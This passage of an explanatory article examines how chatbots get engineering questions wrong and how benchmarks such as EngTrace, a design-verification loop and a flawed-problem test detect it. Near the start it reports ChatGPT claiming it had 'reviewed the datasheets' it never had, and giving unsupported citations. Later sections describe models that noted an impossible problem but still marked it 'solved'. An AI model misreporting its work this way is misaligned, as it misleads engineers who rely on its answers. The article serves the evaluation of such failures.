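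The engineer asked whether one electronic switch, the MAX4936, could replace another, the MAX4937. ChatGPT replied that they differed in operating voltage, output current and package, with five pins on one and eight on the other. The voltages and currents were actually the same, and both parts had 56 pins. When the engineer then asked whether the pins matched, ChatGPT said the switches had three and six pins.

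When the engineer objected, ChatGPT apologised, wrote that "upon reviewing the datasheets" it could see more pins, and changed its counts to four and eight. The new counts were also wrong. ChatGPT had not reviewed the datasheets, because this version had no internet access and nobody had given them to it.

For another chip, ChatGPT gave a maximum data rate of 1 gigabit per second. The real limit was 0.5 megabits per second, 2,000 times lower. A units check would not catch this error, and 1 gigabit per second is a normal rate for other chips.

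The engineer then asked which of two coloured wires in a connector was the ground wire, and requested a reference. ChatGPT gave a link to the manufacturer's datasheet. The link worked, but the datasheet did not contain the information. When the engineer pointed this out, ChatGPT changed the wire colours in its answer from pink and green to red, black and yellow, and gave the same link again.

### What changes when a chatbot can search

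Many chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find. A user can spot a made-up address in seconds by opening the link, but checking whether the page supports the claim takes longer. The wiring answer, produced without a search, linked to a real page that did not support it.

SE GPT, which retrieves text from the association's magazine articles and webinars and links to them, made a less obvious error. When Campbell and colleagues asked how to validate a computer model of a structure, part of its answer applied only to masonry. They followed the reference and found an article about a masonry project. SE GPT had reported the article correctly but presented its advice as if it applied to all materials.

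Web search also gave mixed results. Copilot used the same underlying model as ChatGPT and could search the web, but got five fewer answers right. Two of the five chatbots, Copilot and SE GPT, correctly answered a question that needed only a number from ASCE 7, the minimum wind pressure for cladding. In the Hong Kong test, web search may have helped Grok-4 get the top score, but Grok-4 used about ten times as many tokens per question as Gemini 3 Flash in its standard mode.

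The search method matters too. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for answering questions on the National Building Code of Canada. The most robust was Elasticsearch, which looks for matching words. Keyword search also worked best for quoting the Formula SAE rules.

### A procedure for tracing an answer

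An engineer can trace most answers in five steps. The example is another question that all five chatbots got wrong, about the compressive strength of an 8x8 post of No. 1 Douglas fir-larch.

1. Find the document and edition. American design values for wood are in the supplement to the National Design Specification for Wood Construction.
2. Find the clause or table. According to the raters, Claude took its value from Table 4A.
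3. Compare the wording and the value. Table 4A lists 1,500 pounds per square inch for this wood and grade, so the value is real.
4. Check the scope. Table 4A covers lumber two to four inches thick. An 8x8 post belongs in Table 4D, which gives 1,000.
5. Record the result, with the edition and the place in the document. Here the record would be "real value, wrong table", which is a misapplied rule.

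Claude's answer fails only the fourth step. Claude and Gemini both used the same wrong table. The raters found the rest of Claude's calculation correct, so the error would overstate the post's strength by 50%.

If the clause cannot be found, the record should list the editions searched, so that someone else can check a finding such as "not in the 2022 edition". Calling the clause "invented" requires a wider search, as Claude's load combinations show.

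### Tracing entries in a reference list

The same steps work for academic references. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested whether students notice wrong chatbot answers. Two entries in their reference list give preprint numbers that lead to papers with different titles and authors.

| Title and authors in the reference list | Paper at the preprint number |
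|---|---|
| *Evaluating GPT-4 on undergraduate statics problems*, by Patel, Singh and Zhang | *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, by Hope and colleagues |
| *Can ChatGPT pass an undergraduate control systems course?*, by Chen, Morales and Gupta | *The Lazy Student's Dream*, by Puthumanaillam and colleagues |

Preprints sometimes change title between versions, so a checker should also look at earlier versions before recording a title as wrong. The record should include the mismatch but no guess about its cause.

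The next step is to compare each paper's content with the claim it is cited for. Deutsch and Oca cite the first entry for errors with angled forces, confusion between tension and compression, and non-existent forces. Hope and colleagues report all of these, although they tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, while Deutsch and Oca refer to GPT-4. The second entry is cited for the claim that ChatGPT passed the structured work in a control course but did worse on open-ended projects, as Puthumanaillam and colleagues found. In both cases, the title and authors in the entry do not match the paper at the given number, but that paper largely supports the claim.

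A third citation takes more work to check. Deutsch and Oca credit another paper with repeated trials of basic mechanics problems in which average errors sometimes exceeded 10%. Hope and colleagues found a similar average error, 13.7%, over 100 force calculations. Deutsch and Oca may have cited the wrong paper, but both papers could contain such a result, so the checker has to look for it in the cited paper.

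These entries do not show how often chatbots make up references, and neither Campbell and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues give a count for engineering answers. To produce one, researchers would need to trace every reference in a sample of answers and report separately how many did not exist, how many had wrong details and how many did not support the claim they were cited for.

### Letting a solver and a code checker decide

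Tracing every value by hand is slow, so some researchers use other programs to do the calculations and check the results. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose dimensions and materials for beams, trusses and frames. A finite element program calculated the stresses and deflections, and a code checker compared them with fixed limits. If a design failed, the checker sent the model a list of violations and the model tried again, up to ten times.

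Suppose the model generates a design for a simply supported beam with a 12 m span. The deflection limit is 1/250 of the span, or 48 mm. If the solver calculates 58 mm, the checker returns a message that the deflection is 21% over the limit, with an instruction to make the beam deeper or use a higher grade of material. For a rectangular beam under a fixed load, deflection is inversely proportional to the cube of the depth, so a beam 7% deeper would deflect by 58/1.07³ = 47 mm and pass.

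Once a design passes, a second stage scores its safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the scores are too low, the model generates three alternatives, and the solver and checker test each one.

| Structure | Cases | Compliant designs without the repair loop | Compliant designs with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beams | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beams | 8 | 100% | 100% |
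| Continuous beams | 9 | 56% | 100% |
| Trusses | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frames | 9 | 0% | 93% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

A single prompt to the model, one agent with access to all the tools, and five cooperating agents without the loop all reached 56.8%. Adding agents did not help until the checker's results went back to the model. The full system's designs also used about 6% less material on average, because the model had made some of the other designs much stronger than necessary.

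The 98.6% comes from 440 runs, but these were ten repetitions of the same 44 cases. Luo and colleagues are also inconsistent about which designs needed repair. They list eight simply supported beams and no continuous beams as initially non-compliant, yet without the loop all simply supported beams passed and four continuous beams failed. This casts doubt on their estimates of what each stage contributed, but does not change the overall improvement.

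The same checker guided the repairs and decided whether the final design passed. A design that passed therefore meets the rules the researchers programmed, but could still break one they left out or entered wrongly. They tested the solver separately on ten standard structures, where its results were within 1–3% of known solutions or an independent program's results.

The solver also cannot detect when the model has misinterpreted the request. If the model takes a total length to be a single span, the solver will accurately analyse a beam the user did not describe. The system shows the user a drawing of the structure, its supports and its loads before the calculation, which is meant to catch such errors. In the main tests, scripts supplied the user's replies, so the results do not measure how often a person would notice the mistake.

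When a design breaks a rule, the system can retrieve the relevant clause from the Chinese codes for concrete and steel and cite it in the report. In a test on nine of the cases, every design still passed with this retrieval turned off, but compliance fell to 71% when the repair stage was removed. The model used the measured violations to correct its designs, while the citations let an engineer trace a violation to the code.

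Compliance also stayed at 100% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the original model, DeepSeek V4, though this was tested on only five cases. The researchers could not include a third model, Qwen-Max, because their program could not read its output format.

Six of the 440 runs, all for frames, ended with a design that broke the rules. The frames' layouts were poor from the start, and the model could change only member sizes. In these cases the system stops after the tenth attempt, marks the design as failed, lists the remaining violations and leaves the decision to the engineer.

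## Checking derivations as well as final answers in EngTrace

The code checker in that structural design system tests only finished designs, not the model's reasoning. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that checks the steps leading to an answer as well as the answer itself. Its October 2026 version has 150 problem templates, 30 each in chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering.

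A template is a short program that writes problems. One template writes problems about a mass attached to two springs. It picks the mass, the stiffness of each spring, and whether the springs sit side by side (in parallel) or end to end (in series). Suppose it picks a mass of 10 kg and spring stiffnesses of 6,000 N/m and 3,000 N/m. In parallel, the stiffnesses add up to 9,000 N/m, and the natural frequency is √(9,000/10) = 30 rad/s. In series, the combined stiffness is (6,000 × 3,000)/9,000 = 2,000 N/m, and the natural frequency is about 14.1 rad/s.

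Because the program calculates these values as it generates the question, it can also write a reference solution that contains every intermediate value. The researchers drew 15 problems from each template, 2,250 in total, and kept the random seed private so that the exact questions were unlikely to be in the models' training data. In 92 of the templates, the 15 problems follow more than one solution route, so a model that always used the series formula would get some of the spring problems wrong.

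### How experts certified the templates

An error in a template could spoil all 15 of its problems. Three LLM judges first checked the templates for faults, and the researchers revised those the judges flagged. The judges then passed 147 of the 150. Three human experts in each branch also reviewed the templates, and a majority rejected 15 of those 147. The researchers kept revising, and after six rounds of review all three experts in each branch had approved every template in it.

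To test the experts' attention, the researchers mixed four faulty templates into each branch's 30. One calculated the effective stress in soil by adding the water pressure to the total stress instead of subtracting it. Another used the power 3/4 instead of 2/3 in Manning's formula for the flow in a channel. The experts knew that some items were faulty but not which. Every expert rejected all four, for 60 correct rejections out of 60. They had to solve one problem from each template by hand before seeing the reference solution. Every planted defect put at least one wrong number into that solution, so comparing it with their own would often have exposed the defect.

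### Three measures of a solution

Final-answer accuracy is the average score for the final answers, with 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong or missing one. A program accepts the model's value ŷ for the reference value y if

|cŷ − y| ≤ max(0.002|y|, min(c·u(ŷ), 0.01|y|), u(y)).

Here c is a unit conversion such as 1,000, and u is one unit in the last digit shown. In most cases, the answer must therefore be within 0.2% or differ by no more than one in the last digit. For a waiting-time problem with the answer 3.45 minutes, the program accepted 3.44. Two experts called that wrong, because the unrounded value was 3.4475.

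The program also ignores the signs of numbers, because engineers use different sign conventions. It would therefore accept a truss bar force with the right magnitude but the wrong sign, the mistake GPT-4o and o1-preview made in the statics tests.

Milestone coverage is the share of the reference solution's intermediate and final values that a response reaches:

coverage = milestones reached / all milestones.

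The program looks for each value in the response, allowing a 0.5% difference and a change of units. An LLM judge, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, then decides whether the response reached any of the missing values in another form.

A valid solution can get a low score. One problem asked for the vorticity of a flow, which measures how fast the fluid spins locally. The reference solution calculated two derivatives, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracted the first from the second to get 3.9. A model simplified the expression to 3x, substituted x = 1.3, and also got 3.9. Its method was valid, but its coverage was one third because it never stated the two derivatives.

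The arithmetic check recalculates each numerical step it can read. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300 because the result should be 0.95263. A final answer can easily be marked correct despite an error like this, of about 0.04%, because the error is too small to push the result outside the tolerance.

A wrong answer from the model Qwen3-235B-2507 shows how the three measures work together. The question asked for the viscosity of a gas and supplied the formula

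μ = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ × √(MT)/(σ²Ω),

with the molar mass M in grams per mole and the molecular diameter σ in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The constant 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ works only with those units. Judging by its intermediate values, the model converted M to kilograms and σ to metres, so its last step was 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹. This equals about 6.8 × 10¹³ pascal-seconds, an absurd viscosity for a gas. The model wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵, which looks plausible but is about three times the correct value.

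The program marked the final answer wrong and flagged the division, but the model had already made an error by using a real formula with the wrong units. The milestone score partly hid this error because the response got credit for three of the seven milestones, all of them values in the converted units that caused the error.

### Results for eleven models

Each model answered all 2,250 questions once, without tools or reference documents. The researchers turned on extended reasoning for every model that had the setting.

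| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Templates with all 15 problems solved | Milestone coverage | Correct answers with flagged arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 87% | 0.92 | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.980 | 83% | 0.91 | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.972 | 85% | 0.91 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 72% | 0.89 | 7.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.969 | 81% | 0.90 | 5.8% |
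| GLM-5.3 | 0.950 | 81% | 0.90 | 1.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.942 | 73% | 0.88 | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.917 | 69% | 0.88 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 0.899 | 51% | 0.89 | 23.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 31% | 0.81 | 14.7% |

The top models' final-answer scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the models. Reliability varies more. No model failed all 15 problems on more than five templates, but the weakest model solved all 15 on only 31% of templates, while the strongest did so on 90%. A benchmark with one problem per template would not have shown this difference.

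The flagged arithmetic is harder to interpret. Experts read 189 of the flags and confirmed 171 as real slips. But Qwen3-235B-2507 showed about ten readable calculations per response, while the other models showed between three and six, so it could get more flags than they did without making more slips.

These scores are also much higher than those in an earlier version of the paper, which covered three branches. The best of the 27 models in that version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got only 65% of final answers right, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 92% in the new version. Much of that difference probably comes from changes to the problems and the marking.

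### What experts found in the wrong answers

Gull and colleagues also had experts read 137 wrong answers from four of the models, with three experts reading each one. The experts went through six possible errors in a fixed order and stopped at the first that applied:

1. Hallucination: a value, constant or equation that appears in no engineering reference.
2. Setup: a wrong framing of the problem, such as a wrong boundary condition.
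3. Formula: a wrong equation or principle after a correct setup.
4. Unit: a missing conversion or mixed units.
5. Sign: a wrong sign or direction.
6. Calculation: wrong arithmetic or algebra after everything else was right.

The table gives the label that most of the three experts chose.

| Error | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (8%) |
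| Setup | 3 (16%) | 2 (5%) | 2 (5%) | 6 (15%) |
| Formula | 2 (11%) | 5 (13%) | 7 (18%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign | 0 | 2 (5%) | 2 (5%) | 0 |
| Calculation | 12 (63%) | 29 (74%) | 28 (72%) | 18 (45%) |
| No error | 2 (11%) | 1 (3%) | 0 | 4 (10%) |
| Answers read | 19 | 39 | 39 | 40 |

Calculation slips account for 87 of the 137 answers, or 64%. Only three answers, all from gpt-oss-20b, contained something not found in any reference. EngTrace's definition of hallucination is close to that of an invented rule but also covers invented values, so fewer than three answers may contain invented equations.

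The formula category does not distinguish a misstated rule from a misapplied one. An expert could also have labeled the use of PL/8 for a simply supported beam as a setup error, if the model had treated the ends as fixed. Formula errors rose with difficulty, from 3% of the experts' labels on easy problems to 17% on intermediate ones and 28% on advanced ones.

The wrong answers came from runs at each provider's default settings, with extended reasoning off for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B. The mix of errors could be different with reasoning on. Recording only the most basic error in each solution also hides any others. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* analysed an older Gemini model's solutions in fluid mechanics, heat transfer and mechanics of materials, and found that errors rarely occurred alone.

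### Misstated rules behind correct answers

All these readings started from a wrong final answer. A student or engineer could also get a correct answer along with a false rule, and then use that rule on the next problem.

To test their checks, Gull and colleagues introduced one error into each of 120 correct solutions. In 60, they changed a digit in an intermediate value. In the other 60, they misstated a rule, criterion or formula but left every number unchanged.

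One of these solutions concerned flow in a rectangular channel. The channel's hydraulic radius R is the area A of the flowing water divided by the wetted perimeter P, the length of the bed and sides that the water touches. A channel 4.8 m wide with water 1.35 m deep has the solution's area of 6.48 m² and wetted perimeter of 7.5 m. The original step read R = A/P = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m. The researchers changed it to R = P/A = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m.

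The stated formula is now inverted, but the calculation still uses the correct one. The final answer matches, every milestone is present, and 6.48/7.5 equals 0.864. The automatic checks that work without an LLM judge flagged none of the 60 misstated rules.

The researchers then tried four LLM judges. Each judge saw the altered step and, separately, the original. They counted a defect as caught only if the judge labelled the altered step an error and accepted the original.

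| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Changed digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 (37%) | 52 of 60 (87%) |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 (33%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 (31%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 (13%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |

The MiMo figure is out of 51 because some calls to the model returned no reply. GPT-5 and Grok caught the inverted hydraulic radius, but MiMo did not.

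The judges raised no false alarms on the original steps, and their instructions included the reference solution. They could also label a step "other", a category for nonsense, hallucinations and formatting errors. Counting those labels as catches raises the best result to only 33 of the 60 false rules.

Someone who used the false formula as written would get a hydraulic radius of 7.5/6.48 = 1.16 instead of 0.864. Because Manning's formula multiplies by the hydraulic radius to the power 2/3, the calculated flow would be about 22% too high. A units check, one of the four checks available to a human grader, would reveal the error, because a perimeter divided by an area is not a length.

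### A false formula that gives the right number

In the planted steps, the written formula and the calculation disagree. A false formula can also produce the correct number by coincidence. Suppose a chatbot solves the simply supported beam from the first section with

M = PL²/16.

For P = 10 kN and L = 4 m, this gives 10 × 16/16 = 10, the same as the correct PL/4. The arithmetic is correct, and anyone comparing the answer with a key would mark it right.

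A units check would reject this formula, as it rejects PL²/4, but EngTrace's program would not notice, since it compares numbers and ignores the unit written beside them. PL²/16 equals PL/4 multiplied by L/4, so the two agree only when the span is 4 m:

| Span | PL²/16 | PL/4, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 5.6 | 7.5 kN·m |
| 4 m | 10 | 10 kN·m |
| 6 m | 22.5 | 15 kN·m |

An engineer who reused the false formula would make a 6 m beam stronger than necessary. For a 3 m beam, the formula would underestimate the moment by 25%, which could make the beam unsafe.

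EngTrace uses 15 problems per template, which would expose the formula PL²/16 because a model that really calculated with it would fail as soon as the span changed. Checking final answers would not catch the inverted hydraulic radius in any number of versions if the model kept writing P/A while calculating A/P.

A program could catch that kind of error by substituting the known values into the formula as written and comparing the result with the number that follows. EngTrace's arithmetic check skips symbolic expressions. The extra check would miss PL²/16 at a span of 4 m, so a careful grader would need both.

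### How often this happens without planting

The experiment measured how well the checks detect misstated rules, not how often models write them. Gull and colleagues planted the defects because real ones were rare. In a separate set of 300 responses from five other models, experts had marked 178 incorrect steps in solutions that reached correct answers, and 175 of those steps were calculation slips.

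*TPS-CalcBench*, a harder set of graduate-level heat-shield problems, includes a task to prove that certain aerodynamic coefficients stop depending on the Mach number at very high speeds. GPT-5.2 reached the right conclusion using Prandtl–Glauert theory, which works at moderate supersonic speeds but breaks down at the hypersonic speeds in the question. A check of the conclusion alone would have passed this answer, but the LLM judge gave zero for the choice of formula.

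In that benchmark, choosing the wrong formula was the most common error, at about 18% of error labels, whereas calculation slips dominated in EngTrace. The subject probably explains much of the difference. GPT-5.2 averaged 93 out of 100 on Newtonian theory, which many textbooks cover, and 12 on viscous interaction, which appears mainly in specialist works. This fits the prediction that models make more errors in formulas that appear in few texts, although an LLM judge gave the scores.

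In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked directly for correct answers without a valid derivation. They had models solve hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and counted a solution as "hacked" if the model guessed, searched or tried candidates at the step the problem was meant to test. The share of hacked solutions rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

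In physics, 66% of the hacked solutions involved guessing a formula. The model proposed a form from memory or from the units, then adjusted or checked its constants instead of deriving it. Many of these formulas are probably real ones that the model remembered, and a correct formula without a derivation is not an invented rule. But the reader has no more reason to trust it than a false formula that fits the same data.

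Ren and colleagues also found that their automatic judge missed many hacked solutions. Among 300 solutions labelled by experts, it flagged 61% of those labelled hacked overall, and 58% in physics. Only one expert labelled each solution, so some of the disagreement may come from the experts.

### Why LLM judges miss false rules

Many LLM judges seem to rely heavily on whether the numbers match. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) examined five models marking GPT-3.5's answers to physics questions and found that they sometimes accepted wrong answers that looked plausible. Giving the models the correct solution resolved 85% of these errors, because they then had a number to compare with the answer.

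Giving the judges a solution also made them reject more correct answers that were worded or rounded differently. When the researchers slightly altered the solution to make it wrong, in some cases all five judges rejected a correct answer because it didn't match.

This could explain why EngTrace's judges did better on changed digits than on misstated rules. A changed digit makes the numbers differ from the reference solution. When a rule is misstated but the numbers are right, only the formula differs, so to notice the error the judge has to read the formula and know, or look up, what it should be.

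Using several judges is not an easy remedy. Gull and colleagues also tested an older grading method with a panel of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Excluding one weak model's responses, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it received. The panel method caught only 9 of the 60 misstated rules.

Human readers might not do much better. The experts who certified the templates found every planted defect, but those defects changed numbers. Gull and colleagues don't report how many of the 60 misstated rules an expert would catch. The MIT researchers who tested GPT-4 overlooked a wrong centre-of-mass formula in the conversations they published.

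### Supplying equations, Python or more reasoning

To test whether models fail because they cannot remember formulas, the researchers added the governing equations to 405 questions, without data tables or constants. In a separate test on 450 questions, they gave two models access to a Python interpreter, which runs calculations exactly. They also compared models with extended reasoning on and off.

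| Change | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations supplied | gpt-oss-20b | 0.810 | 0.878 |
| Equations supplied | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.853 | 0.837 |
| Equations supplied | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Python offered | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Python offered | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.982 | 0.992 |
| Reasoning on | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.862 | 0.964 |
| Reasoning on | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.884 | 0.898 |
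| Reasoning on | GPT-5.4 | 0.951 | 0.997 |

The equations clearly helped only gpt-oss-20b, the weakest model and the only one whose sampled errors included hallucinations. It gained 6.8 points, partly because fewer responses ran out of space. On the 388 questions it answered both times, it gained 4.4 points. The small changes for the other two models could be due to chance.

Offering the models Python made no clear difference to accuracy, which is surprising because most of the errors were calculation slips. However, they did not have to use it. GPT-5.4 mini used it on only 18% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 5, which used it on 66%, had little room to improve. In the statics study by Hope and colleagues, GPT-4o got every simple force calculation right once its instructions told it to use Python.

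Extended reasoning had the largest effect. It added about ten points to GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy, and on GPT-5.4's correct answers it cut flagged arithmetic from 11.7% to 2.7%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's gain in this comparison was too small to distinguish from chance, but the model gained a clear 3.8 points on all 2,250 questions. These comparisons don't show whether reasoning reduces misstated rules, because the automatic checks cannot detect them.

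*TPS-CalcBench* included similar tests, which its LLM judge scored out of 100. A one-page formula sheet raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 5.0 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.3. A calculator added 2.7 and 2.1 points, respectively, but did not improve the models' choice of formulas. A model given a list of formulas must still choose the one that fits the conditions.

### Limits of the benchmark

EngTrace uses only text, so it cannot test whether chatbots misread drawings. Its problems, including the advanced one with two springs, are like exam questions, with the relevant data supplied and a definite answer to find. In real projects, engineers often have to find the data and decide what to calculate.

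Some questions, including the one on gas viscosity, give the formula to use. This makes the marking fairer, but the model has less need to invent one. The low count of hallucinations is therefore weak evidence of how often models would hallucinate on questions about an obscure clause or a single manufacturer's product.

The checks cover only the solution a model returns, not the separate reasoning that some models produce first. A model could try a false rule in that reasoning, reject it when it fails and return a solution that omits it. It could also reach the answer by one method and present a different method in the solution.

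The templates discard values that would make a problem physically invalid, so EngTrace does not test whether a model detects impossible problems.

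## Mechanics problems with no possible answer

EngTrace discards physically impossible problems, but Yang and Wang, of Santa Clara University, created them on purpose. In October 2026 they reported how 14 models handled 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a flawed twin, a copy in which one changed value or assumption makes the situation impossible.

The simply supported beam from the first section can illustrate such a flaw. Suppose its cross-section can resist a bending moment of at most 12 kN·m. When the moment at midspan reaches that limit, the steel there yields all the way through and turns like a hinge, so the beam collapses. With a span of 4 m, the midspan moment, PL/4, reaches 12 kN·m at a load of 12 kN. A question about how far the beam sags under 15 kN therefore has no answer. A chatbot could still put 15 kN into the standard formula for sag and get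 a number, but it would be misapplying a real formula.

The 30 pairs come from five designs, with six pairs each.

| Problem | What is impossible in the flawed twin |
|---|---|
| Steel beam over two spans | The load is above the collapse load |
| Beam on a bed that pushes but never pulls | A gauge reading contradicts the mechanics |
| Curved strip that should snap from one shape to another | The strip is too shallow to snap |
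| Turbine disk in a spin test | The speed is above the one at which the disk bursts |
| Disk squeezed onto a shaft | The disk is supposedly tight after a test that loosens it |

The two independent solvers that checked the answer key had to confirm that each flawed problem was impossible. For three of the designs, the researchers also confirmed every flaw with OpenSees, a program for simulating structures in earthquakes.

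The prompts did not mention that a problem might be flawed. The models worked without tools and ended each reply with a short machine-readable record containing their answers and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it left out a required answer. A reply that described the flaw but still gave numbers and the status "solved" counted as a miss. The valid twins served as a control to detect models that replied "cannot solve" to everything.

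### A gauge reading that contradicts the beam

In one pair, a 7.8 m beam rests on a bed that pushes up where the beam presses into it but cannot hold the beam down. Loads of 130 kN and 510 kN act 3.7 m and 6.2 m from the beam's left end, respectively. The questions include which ends lift off the bed and how far.

The solvers found that the left 2.15 m of the beam lifts off and that the left end rises 3.49 mm. In the valid twin, the gauge reading at that end matches this result. The flawed twin is identical except that its gauge shows the end has moved 2.84 mm downward.

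A rough calculation for a perfectly stiff beam shows that the left end should rise. The loads total 640 kN, and the combined load acts (130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2)/640 = 5.69 m from the left end, or 2.11 m from the right. The pressure from the bed forms a triangle that is tallest at the right end. The triangle's centre is a third of the way along from its tall end and must be directly under the combined load, so the triangle is 3 × 2.11 = 6.3 m long. This leaves about 1.5 m of the beam in the air. The real beam also bends, so more of it lifts.

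The paper prints parts of four replies to the flawed twin.

| Model | Status | Use of the gauge reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | Cannot solve | Predicted about 3.49 mm of uplift, pointed out the contradiction and gave no answers |
| Fable 5.1 | Solved | Noted that the reading was inconsistent, set it aside and gave the answers for a lifted end |
| Sonnet 5 | Solved | Took the reading as proof that the end stayed down and gave answers for full contact |
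| Haiku 4.5 | Solved | Took the reading as the end's true displacement and built its answers on it |

Only GPT-6-Astra rejected the problem. Yang and Wang sort the misses into three classes:

- Noted: the reply states the flaw but still reports "solved", as Fable 5.1's did.
- Misjudged: the reply includes a check that could have revealed the flaw but draws the wrong conclusion. Sonnet 5 correctly wrote that a lifted end would not show a downward reading, but it used the reading to decide what the beam did instead of checking the reading against the loads.
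- Unexamined: the reply neither checks for the flaw nor mentions it, as with Haiku 4.5.

Two AI raters, GPT-6-Sol and Sonnet 5.5, sorted 232 misses into three classes without knowing which model had written each reply. They agreed on 94%, and GPT-6-Astra settled the rest. All three raters were also among the models tested. The researchers chose the three classes after seeing where the raters disagreed on a four-class version, and no human expert checked the labels. AI raters can miss the same errors, as the EngTrace judges did with misstated rules. The counts of rejections don't depend on the raters, because a program read the status and answers directly.

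### Solving a problem and rejecting its twin

The table covers 13 of the 14 models. Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| Model | Valid twins solved (of 30) | Flawed twins rejected (of 30) | Valid twins rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
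| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These models rarely rejected a valid problem, and they named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections of flawed twins. In contrast, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed twins but also 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. If the test had included only the flawed twins, gpt-oss-120b would have looked more careful than Opus 4.8.

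Models that solved more problems generally rejected more flawed twins, but there were large exceptions. Opus 4.8 solved seven more valid twins than GPT-5.5 but rejected 21 fewer flawed ones. There was a similar gap on an easier set of single-topic problems, where four models (GPT-6-Astra, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1) solved all 52 standard problems but rejected only 14 to 18 of the 20 flawed ones.

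One reason is that a model can often solve the valid problem without making the comparison that would expose the flaw. In the gauge problem, the loads and the stiffness of the bed determine the answer, so a model can ignore the gauge and still get full marks. To reject the flawed version, it has to compare the gauge reading with its own result and act on the difference. Training and benchmarks that reward only right answers may also discourage models from acting on it.

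Small differences in the table mean little, because 30 pairs from five designs are too few to rank the best models. The researchers kept most of the designs because Sonnet 5 had failed early versions of them, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Results also changed between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed twins in three runs, but only 12 in a new round about a day later, when it still solved 28 valid twins. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its replies varied that much.

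### Twelve misses that stated the flaw

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together missed 12 of their 90 flawed twins, although the AI raters judged that all 12 replies stated the flaw. Eight of the replies concerned the gauge, three the collapsing beam and one the loose disk.

In 11 of the 12 misses, the model answered a corrected version of the problem. The researchers checked this by comparing its numbers with physically possible solutions. The eight gauge replies, for example, matched the answers to the valid version of the problem. Eight of the 12 misses came from this one design, in which the reading is easy to ignore, so the model might correct other kinds of flaw less often.

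In the remaining reply, Opus 5 gave a number that fits no possible state of the beam. The question asked for the residual moment, which remains in a beam after someone loads it until part of the steel yields and then removes the load. The load factor λ is the number of times the basic load that the beam carries, and

residual moment = M(λ) − λM₁,

where M(λ) is the actual moment at that load and M₁ is the moment the basic load would cause if no steel yielded. In a made-up example, M₁ is 100 kN·m, the beam collapses at λ = 2, and M is then 150 kN·m. Unloading from the point of collapse leaves 150 − 2 × 100 = −50 kN·m. If the question states a factor of 2.6, there is no M(2.6), because the beam has already collapsed. Someone could still take the moment at collapse and subtract the full 2.6 × 100, which gives −110 kN·m.

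Opus 5 made this mistake with a stated factor of 2.61 and got 126 kN·m. The older Opus 4.8 made such errors more often. It stated the flaw in eight of its misses, but in five of those eight it still gave numbers for the impossible situation.

### Calculating the limit and still accepting the load

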